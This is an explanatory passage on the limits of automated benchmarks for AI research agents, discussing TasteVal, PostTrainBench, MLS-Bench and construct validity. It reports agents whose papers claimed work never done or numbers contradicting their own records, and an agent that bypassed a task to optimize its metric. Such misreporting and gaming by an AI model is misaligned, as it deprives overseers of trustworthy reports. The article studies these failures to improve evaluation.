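# Why automated benchmarks struggle to measure open-ended scientific research

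## Research benchmarks and what makes science open-ended

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Most benchmarks for language models consist of questions with known answers. In the last few years, researchers have also built benchmarks out of scientific work itself. These usually test agents, which are language models that act in steps and use tools such as a code runner or web search.

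Some scientific work fits this format much better than other work. Suppose an agent has to lower the error of a model that reads medical scans, as measured on a test set that the agent never sees. The agent can make a change, measure the error on similar data, and repeat. The model's final error on the test set then shows how well the agent did. Now suppose the agent is asked why models of this type fail on scans from a new hospital. With no number to lower, the agent has to guess at causes, work out which experiments would distinguish between them, and decide when it has an answer. A grader then has to judge whether that answer is good.

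Both assignments are ordinary work for a scientist. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, describe the difference in terms of hill-climbing, which means making small changes and keeping the ones that improve the score. An agent can reduce error this way, but it cannot use hill-climbing to develop a good set of hypotheses or to recognize that its approach has failed and it should start over.

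The question matters now mainly because of AI research itself. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expects to have an automated AI researcher by 2028, according to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026). *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) points out that AI companies track automated research in their safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities a company will watch for, and that forecasts of superhuman AI depend heavily on estimates of how fast this automation is advancing. But according to Chan and colleagues, current benchmarks mainly cover software engineering and neglect coming up with research ideas and choosing among them. Anyone who bases an estimate on these benchmarks has to make assumptions about the parts they leave out.

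### The parts of a benchmark

A research benchmark has a task, a limit on resources, a required output, a scorer and usually a baseline, which is a reference performance to compare against. *PostTrainBench* (2026), for example, gives each agent a base language model and the name of a test. The agent must train the model further so that it does as well as possible on that test. It has ten hours, internet access and one H100 (a high-end Nvidia chip), but no starter code or training data. It then submits the trained model, and the scorer runs the test on it. The agent may not train on the test's own questions or submit a different model. If it does either, it gets the score of the untouched base model.

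Those rules guard against contamination and reward hacking, two problems that affect every benchmark. Contamination occurs when a test's answers appear in a model's training data or in material the model can look up. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend or allow.

The meaning of a score depends on the baseline. TasteVal covers AI research problems such as selecting training data. For each task, Jaffe and Sherburn wrote a deliberately weak submission and hired at least two human experts to attempt the task under the same limits as the models. They then rescaled the scores so that the weak submission counts as 0 and the best expert attempt as 1. If the weak submission scores 40, the best expert 60 and the agent 70, the agent's rescaled score is (70 − 40) / (60 − 40), or 1.5. The agent's rescaled score would be higher if the average expert score counted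 as 1 instead.

The resources a model is given, such as the number of attempts, affect its score just as much. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives an example from MLE-bench, a benchmark of 75 data-science competitions. OpenAI's o1-preview model reached medal standard in 16.9% of single attempts, but with eight tries at each competition, it did so at least once in 34.1% of the competitions.

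The scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions, also affects the result. In TasteVal, the model under test only describes experiments and reads the reports, while a second model, the same in every run, writes and runs the code. A model that programs poorly but has good experimental judgement could do well under this arrangement and badly under PostTrainBench's.

### Verifiers, rubrics and judges

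The cheapest way to score a benchmark is with a verifier, a program that decides without human judgement whether or how well a system did a task. Many verifiers compare the output with a reference answer, the known correct result. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 81.3% used exact matching for at least part of the score. Other verifiers need no reference answer. A proof assistant such as Lean checks every step of a formal proof, so it can certify a proof that nobody has seen before. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) counts systems in which an AI proposes answers and a program checks them among the clearest successes of automated discovery.

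Outside such fields, reference answers are a problem for benchmark designers, as Abram (2026) explains in *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems*. If a problem has already been solved, an agent with web access may find the solution instead of working it out, but an unsolved problem may have no answer to check against. Designers often accept the risk that agents will find the solution online. *Benchmarking LLM abilities on postdoc-level natural science problems* (2026), for instance, includes only problems with a known solution and a clear mathematical metric.

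A rubric is a written list of criteria by which a person or a model grades an output. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, used rubrics to grade work on questions that have no reference answer. They asked scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, to propose an unpublished follow-up to one of their own papers and to state what a successful follow-up would have to establish. Agents then wrote the follow-up papers, and an AI system checked each one against its rubric. The grading was strict, and a submission had to meet every criterion to pass. None of the 135 submissions did, and 114 failed on integrity, most often because the paper claimed work that the agent had never done or reported numbers that contradicted the agent's own records. A rubric of this kind covers only the criteria that one expert thought of beforehand, so it could miss a good result of an unexpected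 kind.

Judges can also grade without a detailed checklist, as human experts do when they review papers. The judge can also be a language model that grades or compares outputs, called a model judge. Kirgis and colleagues use expert judgement in the shadow evaluation, in which an agent receives the question of an unpublished paper and that paper's authors grade the agent's work. Experts can judge almost anything, but they disagree. Inter-rater reliability, which is how consistently different judges score the same items, can be low. When the AI conference NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions to accept or reject. Model judges are cheaper, but they also make errors. The developers of ChemCrow, a chemistry agent from 2023, reported that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones.

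### The stages of research

*EAIRA* (Cappello, Madireddy and colleagues, 2025), a method from Argonne National Laboratory for evaluating AI research assistants, divides a scientist's work into seven tasks, from posing a question to writing the report. Six stages matter most for measurement: choosing a question, forming hypotheses, designing tests, running them, interpreting the results, and deciding whether to stop or start again. Only running tests usually comes with a stated goal. Designing tests and interpreting results sometimes do, and the other three stages seldom do.

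Researchers rarely start from a specification when they choose a question. In *The Scientist as Problem Solver* (1987), Herbert Simon, who helped to found the field of AI, describes studying how Milwaukee paid for its playgrounds as a student in 1935. Economic theory led him to expect that officials would divide the budget so that the last dollar for maintenance did as much good as the last dollar for activity leaders. Nobody was doing that, and he could not see how anyone could. He began to ask how people decide when they cannot make the comparisons that the theory requires, and he was still working on that question fifty-two years later. It is hard to imagine a scoring rule written in advance that would have rewarded him for noticing the problem. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a coding agent chose its own questions and carried them through to finished papers without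 research input from people, but AI reviewers rated the papers' novelty and generality low. The study identifies formulating questions that matter as the area where such agents most need work.

The next step is hypothesis generation, which means proposing explanations or predictions that can be tested. In the hospital example, the candidates might include different scanners, different patients, or labels that one hospital assigns by a different rule. The researcher has to come up with this list, and careful testing will not add the true cause if it is missing. In *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), AI models experiment on unfamiliar worlds and must commit to a physical law. They failed to consider the right kind of law in nine failed runs of GPT-5.5 and six of Claude Opus 4.7.

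Designing a test has a stated goal when the hypothesis is precise and the measure is settled, but often neither is true. About half of the follow-up directions that Lee and colleagues collected are exploratory, such as finding where a simulation method fails. For these, the agent must decide which experiment would answer the question before it runs anything. Running the experiment is more straightforward, because it is clear whether the code works and the job finishes. The agents in the shadow evaluations completed all of this engineering without human help.

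The agents did much worse at interpreting results. One was looking for a way to detect when a model is given data unlike its training data. It tested a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no internal signal would. The reviewer, who had spent months on the same question, called this "a huge leap". A program could have checked the agent's arithmetic, but the agent's error was to generalize from the few signals it had tested to all of them.

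The last decision, whether to stop or start again, is the hardest to specify as a task because it depends on everything before it. Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents access to AI reviewers, and the agents' own reviewer rejected every draft. The agents responded by adding caveats, and neither fundamentally changed its approach after the first ten hours of a six-day run.

Jaffe and Sherburn divide these stages into implementation and research taste, a distinction many researchers now use. Implementation covers writing code, debugging it and running experiments. Research taste is the skill of choosing questions, designing experiments and deciding what results show. Their benchmark measures only the experimental part of taste. It sets the problem in advance, so it does not test whether a model can find one worth solving.

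### Well-structured and ill-structured problems

The underlying distinction is older than language models. Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, listed six characteristics of a well-structured problem:

1. There is a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution, and a mechanical process for applying it.
2. The solver can represent the starting point, the goal and every state it might reach or consider on the way.
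3. It can represent the moves from one state to another.
4. It can represent any knowledge that it might acquire about the problem.
5. If the problem involves acting on the outside world, the representation predicts accurately what each action will do.
6. All of this takes only a practicable amount of computation and search.

A problem is ill-structured if it lacks some feature of a well-structured one. Simon's example was an architect designing a house without a standard plan to copy. At the outset, the architect has no definite test for a good design, and no list could cover every material and method they might consider. Lowering a model's test error easily meets the requirement for a definite test, but explaining why the model fails at new hospitals is ill-structured, because no mechanical procedure can certify that an explanation is right and the possible causes have no clear limit.

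Simon thought the difference between well-structured and ill-structured problems was one of degree. An architect designing a house's heating system is working on a quite well-structured problem, even though designing the whole house is an ill-structured one. He also argued that problems in the world start out ill structured and become well structured "only in the process of being prepared for the problem solvers."

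Benchmark designers pick the question, settle the measure and often supply the data, so the score covers only the work that is left. The agent still has real thinking to do. Simon and his collaborator Allen Newell argued that if all the real thinking went into structuring a problem, only the first of a series of similar tasks would be a problem for anyone, since the solver could reuse the structure for the others. But Simon granted that a great deal of problem-solving effort does go into structuring problems, and a benchmark that supplies the structure cannot measure that effort.

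None of this shows that machines cannot do open-ended research, meaning research in which the goal, the method or the standard of success is not fixed at the start. Simon thought they could, and saw no reason to think that ill-structured problems call for a new kind of process. By 1987 he could point to programs that had repeated historical discoveries from roughly the scientists' own starting conditions, though several of them began with data that someone had already judged worth explaining. *The Structure of Ill-Structured (and Well-Structured) Problems Revisited* (Reed, 2016) reviews four decades of later research and supports Simon's view, but adds that the same principles apply differently as problems lose their structure. The difficulty for benchmarks is measurement, because a fixed scoring rule might fail to detect an ability to do open-ended research even if an AI system had it.

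### Construct validity

Research ability can't be measured directly, so a benchmark has to measure something else in its place. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Bean and colleagues give the example of some mathematical reasoning benchmarks that reuse questions from AIME, an American school competition that forbids calculators. Because the people who write such exams choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, a model can score well on these questions and still make mistakes with larger numbers. It would therefore be wrong to treat the score as a measure of general mathematical ability.

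*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies two long-standing methods from psychology for checking whether a test measures what it is meant to. Convergent validity requires that scores on two mathematics tests rise and fall together. Discriminant validity requires that they track each other more closely than either tracks scores on a history trivia test. If every test correlates equally with every other, the mathematics tests may be measuring only a general ability to do well on benchmarks.

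The tasks in *NatureBench* (2026) come from papers in the Nature family of journals, and agents try to match the published results. They succeed mainly by turning each scientific problem into a routine machine-learning exercise. The benchmark leaves the choice of method open, and a working scientist might welcome the shortcut, but it makes the score weaker evidence of scientific reasoning. The same analysis also found that methods closer to the original structure of the problem tended to work better, so the score still partly depends on the science.

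*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a task in which an agent had to learn from example data how to solve a family of equations and was scored on its error on new examples. For one of the equations, the agent skipped the learning and went straight to solving it. The reviewers marked the run invalid because the agent had treated the metric as the objective.

Zhang and colleagues grade evaluations on five levels, according to the strongest claim their design can support. The lowest level is the claim that an output looks like research, and the highest is the claim that it makes a scientific contribution. Most of the benchmarks they classify reach the second level, the claim that a system did a specified task correctly, and they place none at the fifth.

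## What a formal metric requires and which research it leaves out

A formal metric is a rule that turns the result of a task into a number without using anyone's judgement. Benchmark designers can write such a rule only for work that meets several requirements, each of which excludes some research. The goal must be fixed beforehand, a program must be able to compute the outcome, checking it must take few resources, feedback must arrive quickly, attempts must be comparable with one another, and the work must have a time limit.

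*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, by the AI researcher Jason Wei, lists similar conditions for the tasks that AI systems learn most easily. People agree on what a good solution is, a program can check a solution in seconds and check many at once, and the check tracks quality closely. Wei observes that virtually all popular benchmarks of the past ten years meet these conditions, and thinks that benchmarks that don't would struggle to become popular. If that is right, most benchmarks omit the same kinds of research, and adding more like them will do little to cover it.

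### What automatic scoring demands

A benchmark's designers have to settle the goal before anyone starts work, because the scoring rule depends on it. Jaffe and Sherburn published one sample task to show the format of TasteVal, their benchmark of experimental judgement. The researcher must choose 500 million tokens (words or word fragments) of training text from about 5 billion tokens of raw web pages in nine languages. A fixed script trains a small language model on the selection, and the score is the model's average error in predicting unseen text, with every language counting equally. The pool contains 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin and 12 million of Zulu, so a researcher might well ask whether the languages should count equally, but the designers have already decided that they should.

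Formal metrics are a poor fit for research whose aim changes along the way. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues argue in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) that the right objective for an investigation changes as results come in. Suppose a material performs much worse in the laboratory than in simulation. A system rewarded for agreement between the two might discard the material, while a scientist might use the mismatch to correct the simulation.

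A small difference in how designers state the goal can remove the hard part of a task. Abram contrasts telling a system that a paper contains an error with asking it to review the paper. The review requires deciding whether anything is wrong, which Abram considers far more realistic and far harder.

A program must also be able to compute the outcome, which excludes much theoretical work. Abram doubts that anyone can put a single score on a theoretical explanation, because a grader would have to weigh its mathematical correctness against its physical plausibility, clarity, novelty and several other qualities. A program can compare an answer with an accepted one, but then it penalizes a system for being right when the accepted answer is wrong. If a benchmark asks for the result of a published paper, a system that finds a mistake in the paper and reports the correct value fails. Bisht and colleagues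 give the example of Dan Shechtman, who in 1982 observed a diffraction pattern with a five-fold symmetry that crystallographers considered impossible for a periodic crystal. A scorer based on the crystallography of the time would have marked his result as an error. Other scientists were hostile to the finding for several years, but Shechtman received a Nobel Prize for it in 2011.

The check has to be quick and inexpensive because designers run it so often. Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models on up to eight tasks, with six attempts at each, for about 950 runs in total. If an expert needed one working day to grade each run, the grading would take one person almost four years. The need for a quick, inexpensive check excludes most work whose quality only a careful reader can judge, and most work that needs a new laboratory experiment for every answer.

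A check can be inexpensive and still take years. Testing whether a battery holds its charge costs almost nothing, but testing a claim that it will last ten years means waiting ten years. Wei gives the example of a new diet. Anyone can propose eating only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether the diet benefits a general population would take years. Benchmarks therefore tend to leave out ageing, long-term safety and slow ecological change, unless the designers can find an early sign to use in place of the eventual result.

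Comparing systems also requires that they start from the same conditions and be scored on the same scale. A biologist studying an oil spill cannot give twenty AI systems the same spill to investigate from the first day. Many ordinary questions also lack a common scale. If one agent investigates a model's failure at a new hospital by studying the scanners and another by studying how the hospital labels its images, both may learn something useful, but there is no standard for deciding which did better.

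Finally, a formal metric requires the work to end. A TasteVal run stops after 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip or 120 hours in total, whichever comes first. No test with such a limit could include the fifty-two years Herbert Simon spent on one question. Researchers also constantly have to decide whether a stalled project deserves another month. A fixed budget removes that decision, because the agent has no other project to spend its remaining hours on.

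### How one benchmark selects its tasks

Jaffe and Sherburn list six criteria that every TasteVal task must meet. The table below pairs each criterion with an example of work that would fail it.

| Criterion | What it requires | Work that would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Uncontaminated | No solutions exist online, and solutions to similar problems do not easily transfer | Repeating a published study |
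| Saturation-resistant | The best achievable score lies far beyond expert performance | Finding out whether a particular gene causes a disease |
| Realistic | The task represents work in frontier AI research and development | Most of biology, chemistry and physics |
| Continuous | Performance falls on a scale instead of being pass or fail | Proving a theorem |
| Non-trivial expert scores | An expert can far exceed a weak solution within 40 hours on one H100 | A problem on which experts may get nowhere |
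| Diverse | The tasks together cover a wide range of AI research topics | One more task on a topic already covered |

These criteria are sensible for a test meant to compare models with experts and to stay useful as the models improve. A pass-or-fail question cannot show how far one system is ahead of another, and a task with a low maximum score cannot distinguish between systems that reach it. Together, however, the criteria favour problems in which more good work keeps producing a somewhat better score. In much of science, an expert may spend forty hours on a hard question and gain only a better idea of what to try next, and that question would fail the requirement on expert scores.

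Tasks that meet the criteria on paper then go through three rounds of review. The designers check the written specification, study trial runs by agents, and have a person try first to cheat the scorer and then to solve the task. They revise or discard tasks that fail, and estimate that designing and building a task took 30 hours on average. Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately made the tasks easy to verify, and scoring usually takes under ten minutes. They also rated the tasks on a list of 16 features that make real work messy, drawn up by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. TasteVal averaged 7.5, compared with about 3.7 for an earlier set of METR's own tasks. TasteVal is messier than many benchmarks of AI research, but its designers say the features it lacks are among the most important in frontier research.

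### The gradient of checking costs

Fields differ widely in how hard it is to find out that an answer is wrong. Bisht and colleagues describe a gradient that begins with mathematics, where a proof assistant takes only seconds to accept a proof or return a detailed list of errors. They do not dispute that AI can work autonomously there.

In materials science, a common check is a density functional theory calculation, which estimates a material's energy by approximating the behaviour of its electrons. The calculation takes hours and yields only a proxy for stability. A favourable result suggests that the material will not break down into other compounds, but it does not show how to make it.

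Making a material can take months, and measurements of it need interpretation before they count as evidence. Researchers measure how well a solid conducts ions, for example, by applying an alternating voltage and recording the response at many frequencies. The response combines the resistances of the crystal itself, the boundaries between its grains and the contacts with the electrodes, and someone with experience has to separate them.

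The differences grow when a system learns by trial and error. Suppose it has 40 hours to search and can check one candidate at a time. If each check takes ten seconds, it can test 14,400 candidates. If each takes three hours, it can test 13, and if each takes three months, it cannot finish one. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik et al., 2026) makes the same contrast between fields. In mathematics and program search, methods that generate and score huge numbers of candidates have improved bounds on problems that had been open for decades. In biomedicine, each test is slow, costly and only partly informative.

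Researchers can speed up a search by using a quicker check, but they learn less from each result. GNoME, a Google DeepMind system, used a computable measure of stability to predict 2.2 million crystal structures. Bisht and colleagues report that two materials scientists, Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, later judged whether the proposals were new, possible to make and useful, and that the overwhelming majority failed at least one of these criteria. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the structures by the time GNoME was published. Nobody has tried to make most of the rest, so this figure is not a success rate, but it does show how far computational screening can outpace laboratory synthesis.

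Designers can sometimes make answers easier to check by preparing in advance. Wei points out that an answer key makes a competition problem trivial to grade, and that a good set of test cases does the same for a program. But this preparation takes effort, and it works only if someone already knows what a good answer looks like.

### Choosing a battery electrolyte by one number

Bisht and colleagues illustrate their argument with the search for solid-state electrolytes. An electrolyte carries ions between a battery's two electrodes, and a solid one could replace the flammable liquid in today's lithium-ion cells. The obvious score is ionic conductivity, which measures how easily ions move through the material. Specialists have learned that high conductivity alone does not make an electrolyte practical, according to *Breaking Bottlenecks in Solid Electrolyte Discovery with Large Artificial Intelligence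 Models* (Cheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026). The material must also block electrons, survive contact with both electrodes, withstand mechanical stress and be practical to manufacture.

Consider two invented candidates. All the numbers in this table are illustrative.

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Conductivity when fresh (millisiemens per centimetre) | 12 | 2 |
| Conductivity after a day in a factory's dry room | 0.5 | 2 |
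| Share of capacity that a test cell keeps after 500 charges | 35% | 90% |

A benchmark that scores the conductivity of fresh material ranks material A first by a factor of six. But A loses nearly all its conductivity under factory conditions, and even a cell made with A and assembled with special care would soon hold little charge.

Candidate A resembles the sulfides, a real family of materials. *Modeling and theoretical design of next-generation lithium metal batteries* (2024) gives a computed conductivity of 12 millisiemens per centimetre for one sulfide, LGPS. *Surface molecular engineering to enable processing of sulfide solid electrolytes* (2024) explains that sulfides react with water. The reaction releases toxic hydrogen sulfide and destroys their conductivity, so researchers handle these materials in sealed boxes of extremely dry gas.

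The natural remedy is to put the missing properties into the score. Suppose that the designer divides each fresh conductivity by 12, so that A gets 1 and B gets about 0.17, and combines this with the share of capacity kept. If conductivity has weight *w* and capacity has weight 1 − *w*, the scores are:

- A: *w* + 0.35(1 − *w*)
- B: 0.17*w* + 0.90(1 − *w*)

A wins whenever *w* is above about 0.4, including when the two properties count equally. The designer could instead reject any material whose cell keeps less than 80% of its capacity and then rank the rest by conductivity, in which case B wins. A program can apply either rule but can't determine which one is right. That depends on what is currently holding back solid-state batteries. Bisht and colleagues likewise point out that scientists have to choose a property before MatterGen can generate candidate materials to meet it. According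 to Cheng and colleagues, the trade-offs also depend on the electrodes, the cell's design and the pressure on it, so a rule that suits one battery may not suit another.

The better score would also take longer to measure. If one charge and discharge takes four hours, 500 of them take 2,000 hours, or about twelve weeks. Designers could save time by using computed properties, as materials scientists do when they screen candidates. *Modeling and theoretical design of next-generation lithium metal batteries* describes one case in which filters for structural stability, chemical stability and low electronic conductivity removed 92.2% of all lithium-containing materials. A filter for high ionic conductivity then removed 93.3% of the remainder, leaving about one in 200. But computed properties can mislead. One simulation found LGPS stable from 0 to 6 volts, while other work found that its chemical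 family has a narrow stable range and reacts strongly with high-voltage cathodes.

Even conductivity is a less reliable metric than it appears. Cheng and colleagues note that a reported value depends on the temperature, the density of the sample, the pressure on it, the electrodes and how the researchers fitted the data. Published papers often omit some of these details.

### The McNamara fallacy

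Candidate A is a mistake that does harm when people forget what the score left out, and the pollster Daniel Yankelovich argued in 1971 that institutions tend to forget. First, people measure what is easy to measure. Then they disregard what is not, presume that it is unimportant, and finally deny that it exists. He named this the McNamara fallacy after Robert McNamara, who ran the US Defense Department during much of the Vietnam War and relied heavily on statistics such as enemy body counts. O'Mahony (2017) finds the same habit in medicine, for example in the use of hospital mortality data and official health-service targets.

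Bisht and colleagues argue that the fallacy now affects which problems scientists choose. Machine learning needs a numerical signal to optimize, and usually a lot of data in a convenient format. Scientists who want to use AI therefore drift towards problems that supply both, rather than starting from what a field needs.

The main evidence for this drift comes from *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which covers 41.3 million papers published since 1980 in biology, chemistry, geology, materials science, medicine and physics. The researchers trained a language model to recognize from titles and abstracts which papers used AI, and identified 310,957, or 0.75% of the total. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times more papers and received 4.84 times more citations than those who did not.

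To compare the range of topics, Hao and colleagues used a second model to place every paper at a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They then drew samples of AI papers and of other papers and calculated what they call the knowledge extent of each sample:

KE = maxᵢ ‖pᵢ − c‖

Here pᵢ is the position of a paper and c is the average position of the sample, so KE is the distance from the centre to the farthest paper. The median KE was 4.63% lower for AI papers, and it was lower in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. Scientists used AI disproportionately in areas with plentiful data, while funding priorities and the original impact of a topic made almost no difference.

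The finding about data fits the argument of Bisht and colleagues well, but the study by Hao and colleagues cannot show that benchmarks narrow science. They did not measure whether benchmarks influenced anyone's choice of topic. They left out computer science and mathematics because they wanted to study scientists who use AI rather than develop it. Most of the AI in their data is older machine learning, such as image classifiers, and their analysis of language models is only preliminary. They also acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause and effect. AI may simply be more useful where data are plentiful.

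Hao and colleagues describe the 4.63% as a shrinking of the topics that scientists study, but they calculated it by comparing AI papers with other papers. AI papers could cluster without anyone abandoning a topic elsewhere, especially when they make up less than 1% of the literature.

Later work suggests that this distinction matters. *When AI Meets Science* (2026) also found clustering. In most fields, the five most common topics made up a share of AI papers about 20 percentage points higher than their share of other papers. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) compared papers from before and after language models arrived, and found that the diversity of topics in physics and mathematics did not change after 2022. Diversity appeared to fall in health and the life sciences, but much of the decline disappeared once the researchers filtered out 105 boilerplate terms.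 *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) found that scientists who used language models to draft papers cited more diverse earlier work.

AlphaFold, one of the best-known products of a formal metric, may even have widened research by drawing scientists to neglected proteins. It predicts the three-dimensional structures of proteins, and scientists can test a prediction unambiguously by comparing it with a structure measured by experiment. Researchers gained access to hundreds of thousands of predicted structures in 2021. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that basic research on proteins with no previously known structure then rose by 15 to 40% relative to research on proteins that already had one. Early-stage drug development has not shown a similar rise so far.

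The evidence that AI narrows science as a whole is therefore mixed, and the evidence that benchmarks do so is indirect. The fallacy is a clearer danger when people interpret scores. TasteVal leaves out the choice of problems, so Jaffe and Sherburn needed an assumption about that skill to use their results in a forecast of AI progress. They assumed that it improves as fast as the skills they measured. They list this assumption and call the results naive extrapolations, but a reader who sees only the forecast could easily miss the assumption.

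### The case for narrow tests

Designers choose narrow tasks because the alternatives have serious problems of their own. Two laboratories that run the same scoring program on the same output should get nearly the same number. They can run it again when a new model appears, at little cost. Jaffe and Sherburn note that forecasters have until now relied on expert judgement to set their assumptions about AI's research taste, and they offer TasteVal as a direct measurement that can be repeated with each new model. (Because the tasks are secret, outsiders cannot repeat it themselves.)

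Abram doubts that any single metric could capture scientific ability but still wants results that can be checked automatically, at least in principle. Physical intuition and critical reasoning are hard to define, but without some working definition nobody can tell whether a system is contributing to discovery or repeating what people already know. Bisht and colleagues also see value in checks that need few resources, and recommend that developers use scientific simulators as verifiers when training AI systems.

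A vague test may well be worse than a narrow one. Suppose a panel rates the two electrolytes for overall promise and gives A a 6 and B a 7. The gap might reflect the materials or who sat on the panel, since the NeurIPS committees that reviewed the same papers disagreed on a quarter of them. A conductivity score is also misleading, but a chemist knows exactly what it omits and can go on to ask about moisture and cathodes.

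This is a good reason to use narrow tests, but not to treat their scores as measures of general research ability. One way to learn how much a narrow test misses is to relax one requirement and see what changes. Jaffe and Sherburn did this on four tasks by withholding the scoring rule and the data used to check progress. Two Claude models then used their computing time roughly half as efficiently, relative to experts who had worked with the rule, although with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. In almost every run, the models built their own test. Claude Opus 5.0 often looked for public data that matched its guess about the hidden test, while the older Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and scores on that data often predicted the final score poorly. The standard benchmark could not have revealed this difference, because it supplies the measure of progress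 from the start.

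## Benchmarks that reward improvement on a fixed measure

Most benchmarks of research ability give an agent a starting point, a measure and a time limit, and score the agent by how much it improves the measure. The measure might be a model's accuracy or training time. A verifier computes the result, so nobody has to read the agent's work.

### From task files to a final score

*MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses this format to test whether agents can invent new methods. In each of its 140 tasks, which cover 12 areas of machine learning, an agent must improve one component of a system, such as the optimizer that adjusts a model during training. The agent receives a description of the problem, the code, and working versions of at least three strong human-designed methods. It has 20 actions, at most three of which can be tests, and it must submit a version it has tested. Each task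 has at least three settings, such as different datasets or model sizes, to show whether a method works in more than one setting.

Much of the design work goes into preventing easy ways to get a high score. The agent can edit only the component under study. Lyu and colleagues make the editable part just large enough to implement every strong human method, and they revise a task if those methods don't reproduce their published performance. They also cap the size of the submitted model, because a larger model can score better without any new idea. When they removed the cap, some oversized submissions beat the best human method.

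The raw results come in different units, so the designers convert them to a common scale. Where TasteVal draws a straight line from the weak submission at 0 to the best expert at 1, MLS-Bench counts the worst human method as 0 and the best as 0.5, which leaves room above human performance. For a measure with a natural maximum, such as accuracy, the formula is:

score = ((x − worst) / (maximum − worst))^γ

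Here x is the agent's result, and the designers choose γ so that the best human method scores exactly 0.5. Suppose the worst human method reaches 60% accuracy and the best reaches 90%. Then γ is about 2.4, and an agent with 80% accuracy scores 0.19, less than two-fifths of the best human method's score. On TasteVal's linear scale, the same agent would score 0.67, two-thirds of the best human method's score. Both figures are correct, but they give different impressions of how close the agent came to the best human method.

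MLS-Bench then combines the scores from the settings with a geometric mean, which penalizes uneven results. A method that scores 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1 in three settings gets 0.33, compared with 0.43 under an ordinary average.

### What the benchmarks have found

The format took shape in 2024 and 2025. MLE-bench used data-science competitions from the site Kaggle and awarded medals using the original leaderboards' thresholds. RE-Bench compared agents directly with people. According to Zhang and colleagues, 61 experts made 71 eight-hour attempts at its seven research-engineering problems. The ranking of agents and people depended on how much time each had. The human figure for 32 hours is the best of four separate eight-hour attempts, so it may understate what someone could do in 32 hours on one problem by building on what they learned in the first eight. PaperBench moved closer to a whole project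 by asking agents to replicate 20 AI papers, but it needed a rubric to grade the replications.

Two newer benchmarks give agents more freedom. *PostTrainBench* pairs four small base models with seven tests, and in each run an agent trains one model for one test. The tests are weighted so that closing the whole gap between the base models and their developers' finished versions on any one test adds about 6.2 points to the overall score. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the base models and 51.1% for the finished versions, so it closed 36% of the gap.

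That figure somewhat overstates what the agent achieved. Without any training, the base models reach 18.1% when the prompt includes a few worked examples, which closes 24% of the gap. Base models often fail these tests because they answer in the wrong format, and according to the study, agents should be able to reach about 30% mainly by correcting this. Although the agents were free to use any method, all of them relied mainly on training the model to imitate example answers.

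Agents sometimes beat a model's developers on a single test. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89% on a test of calling software functions, while Google's own version scored 67%. But Google was building a general assistant, and the agent was optimizing for only this test. Scores on the benchmark also rose quickly, from 9.9% for a model released in September 2025 to 23.2% about six months later. *TrainExplorer* (2026), a November paper on automated training, still uses the benchmark to compare its own method with newer agents such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

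On MLS-Bench, the best human methods averaged 42.6 out of 100, which is below 50 because different human methods win on different measures. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 28.1 on its first test and 36.0 by the end, and it beat the human average in two of the 12 areas, robotics and optimization. Experts who read the submissions found that agents mostly recombined the methods they had been shown and presented the result as new. These agents date from early 2026, and stronger ones have appeared since, so the pattern of failures is now more informative than the scores.

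In an *MLS-Bench* experiment that bears directly on open-ended research, Lyu and colleagues let agents decide how to divide their computing time among small and large trial runs, as a scientist with a limited budget would. The experiment covered five tasks on training language models. Only GPT-5.4 did better with this freedom. The other agents generally got worse results, even though they had strictly more options than before.

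The Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher, another project from 2026, applied the format to a problem in AI safety: how a weaker supervisor can train a stronger model. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) introduced the usual measure, the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (strong model taught by the weak one − weak model) / (strong model taught with correct answers − weak model)

If the weak model scores 60%, the strong model scores 75% after learning from it, and the strong model would have scored 80% if trained on correct answers, then PGR is 15/20, or 0.75. In the 2023 experiments, simple training recovered more than 20% of the gap on language tests, but only about 10% when predicting which chatbot replies people prefer. *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* (2024) reports that GPT-4, taught by a model at the level of GPT-2, typically performed at a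 level between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

In the 2026 project, several agents worked in parallel to find better training methods, and Kirgis and colleagues report that the agents improved on a limited human comparison. This is a real research problem and the agents' progress was measurable, but the researchers can calculate PGR only because they have the correct answers and withhold them. The problem matters most for models that exceed human ability, where nobody may have the correct answers. Someone still has to judge whether the method that performs best in the experiment would work for those models.

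### Time horizons

METR uses human working time as its scale, which lets it compare models on tasks of very different kinds. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that the model completes half the time. METR has people attempt the tasks, gives the same tasks to the model, and fits a curve to the results:

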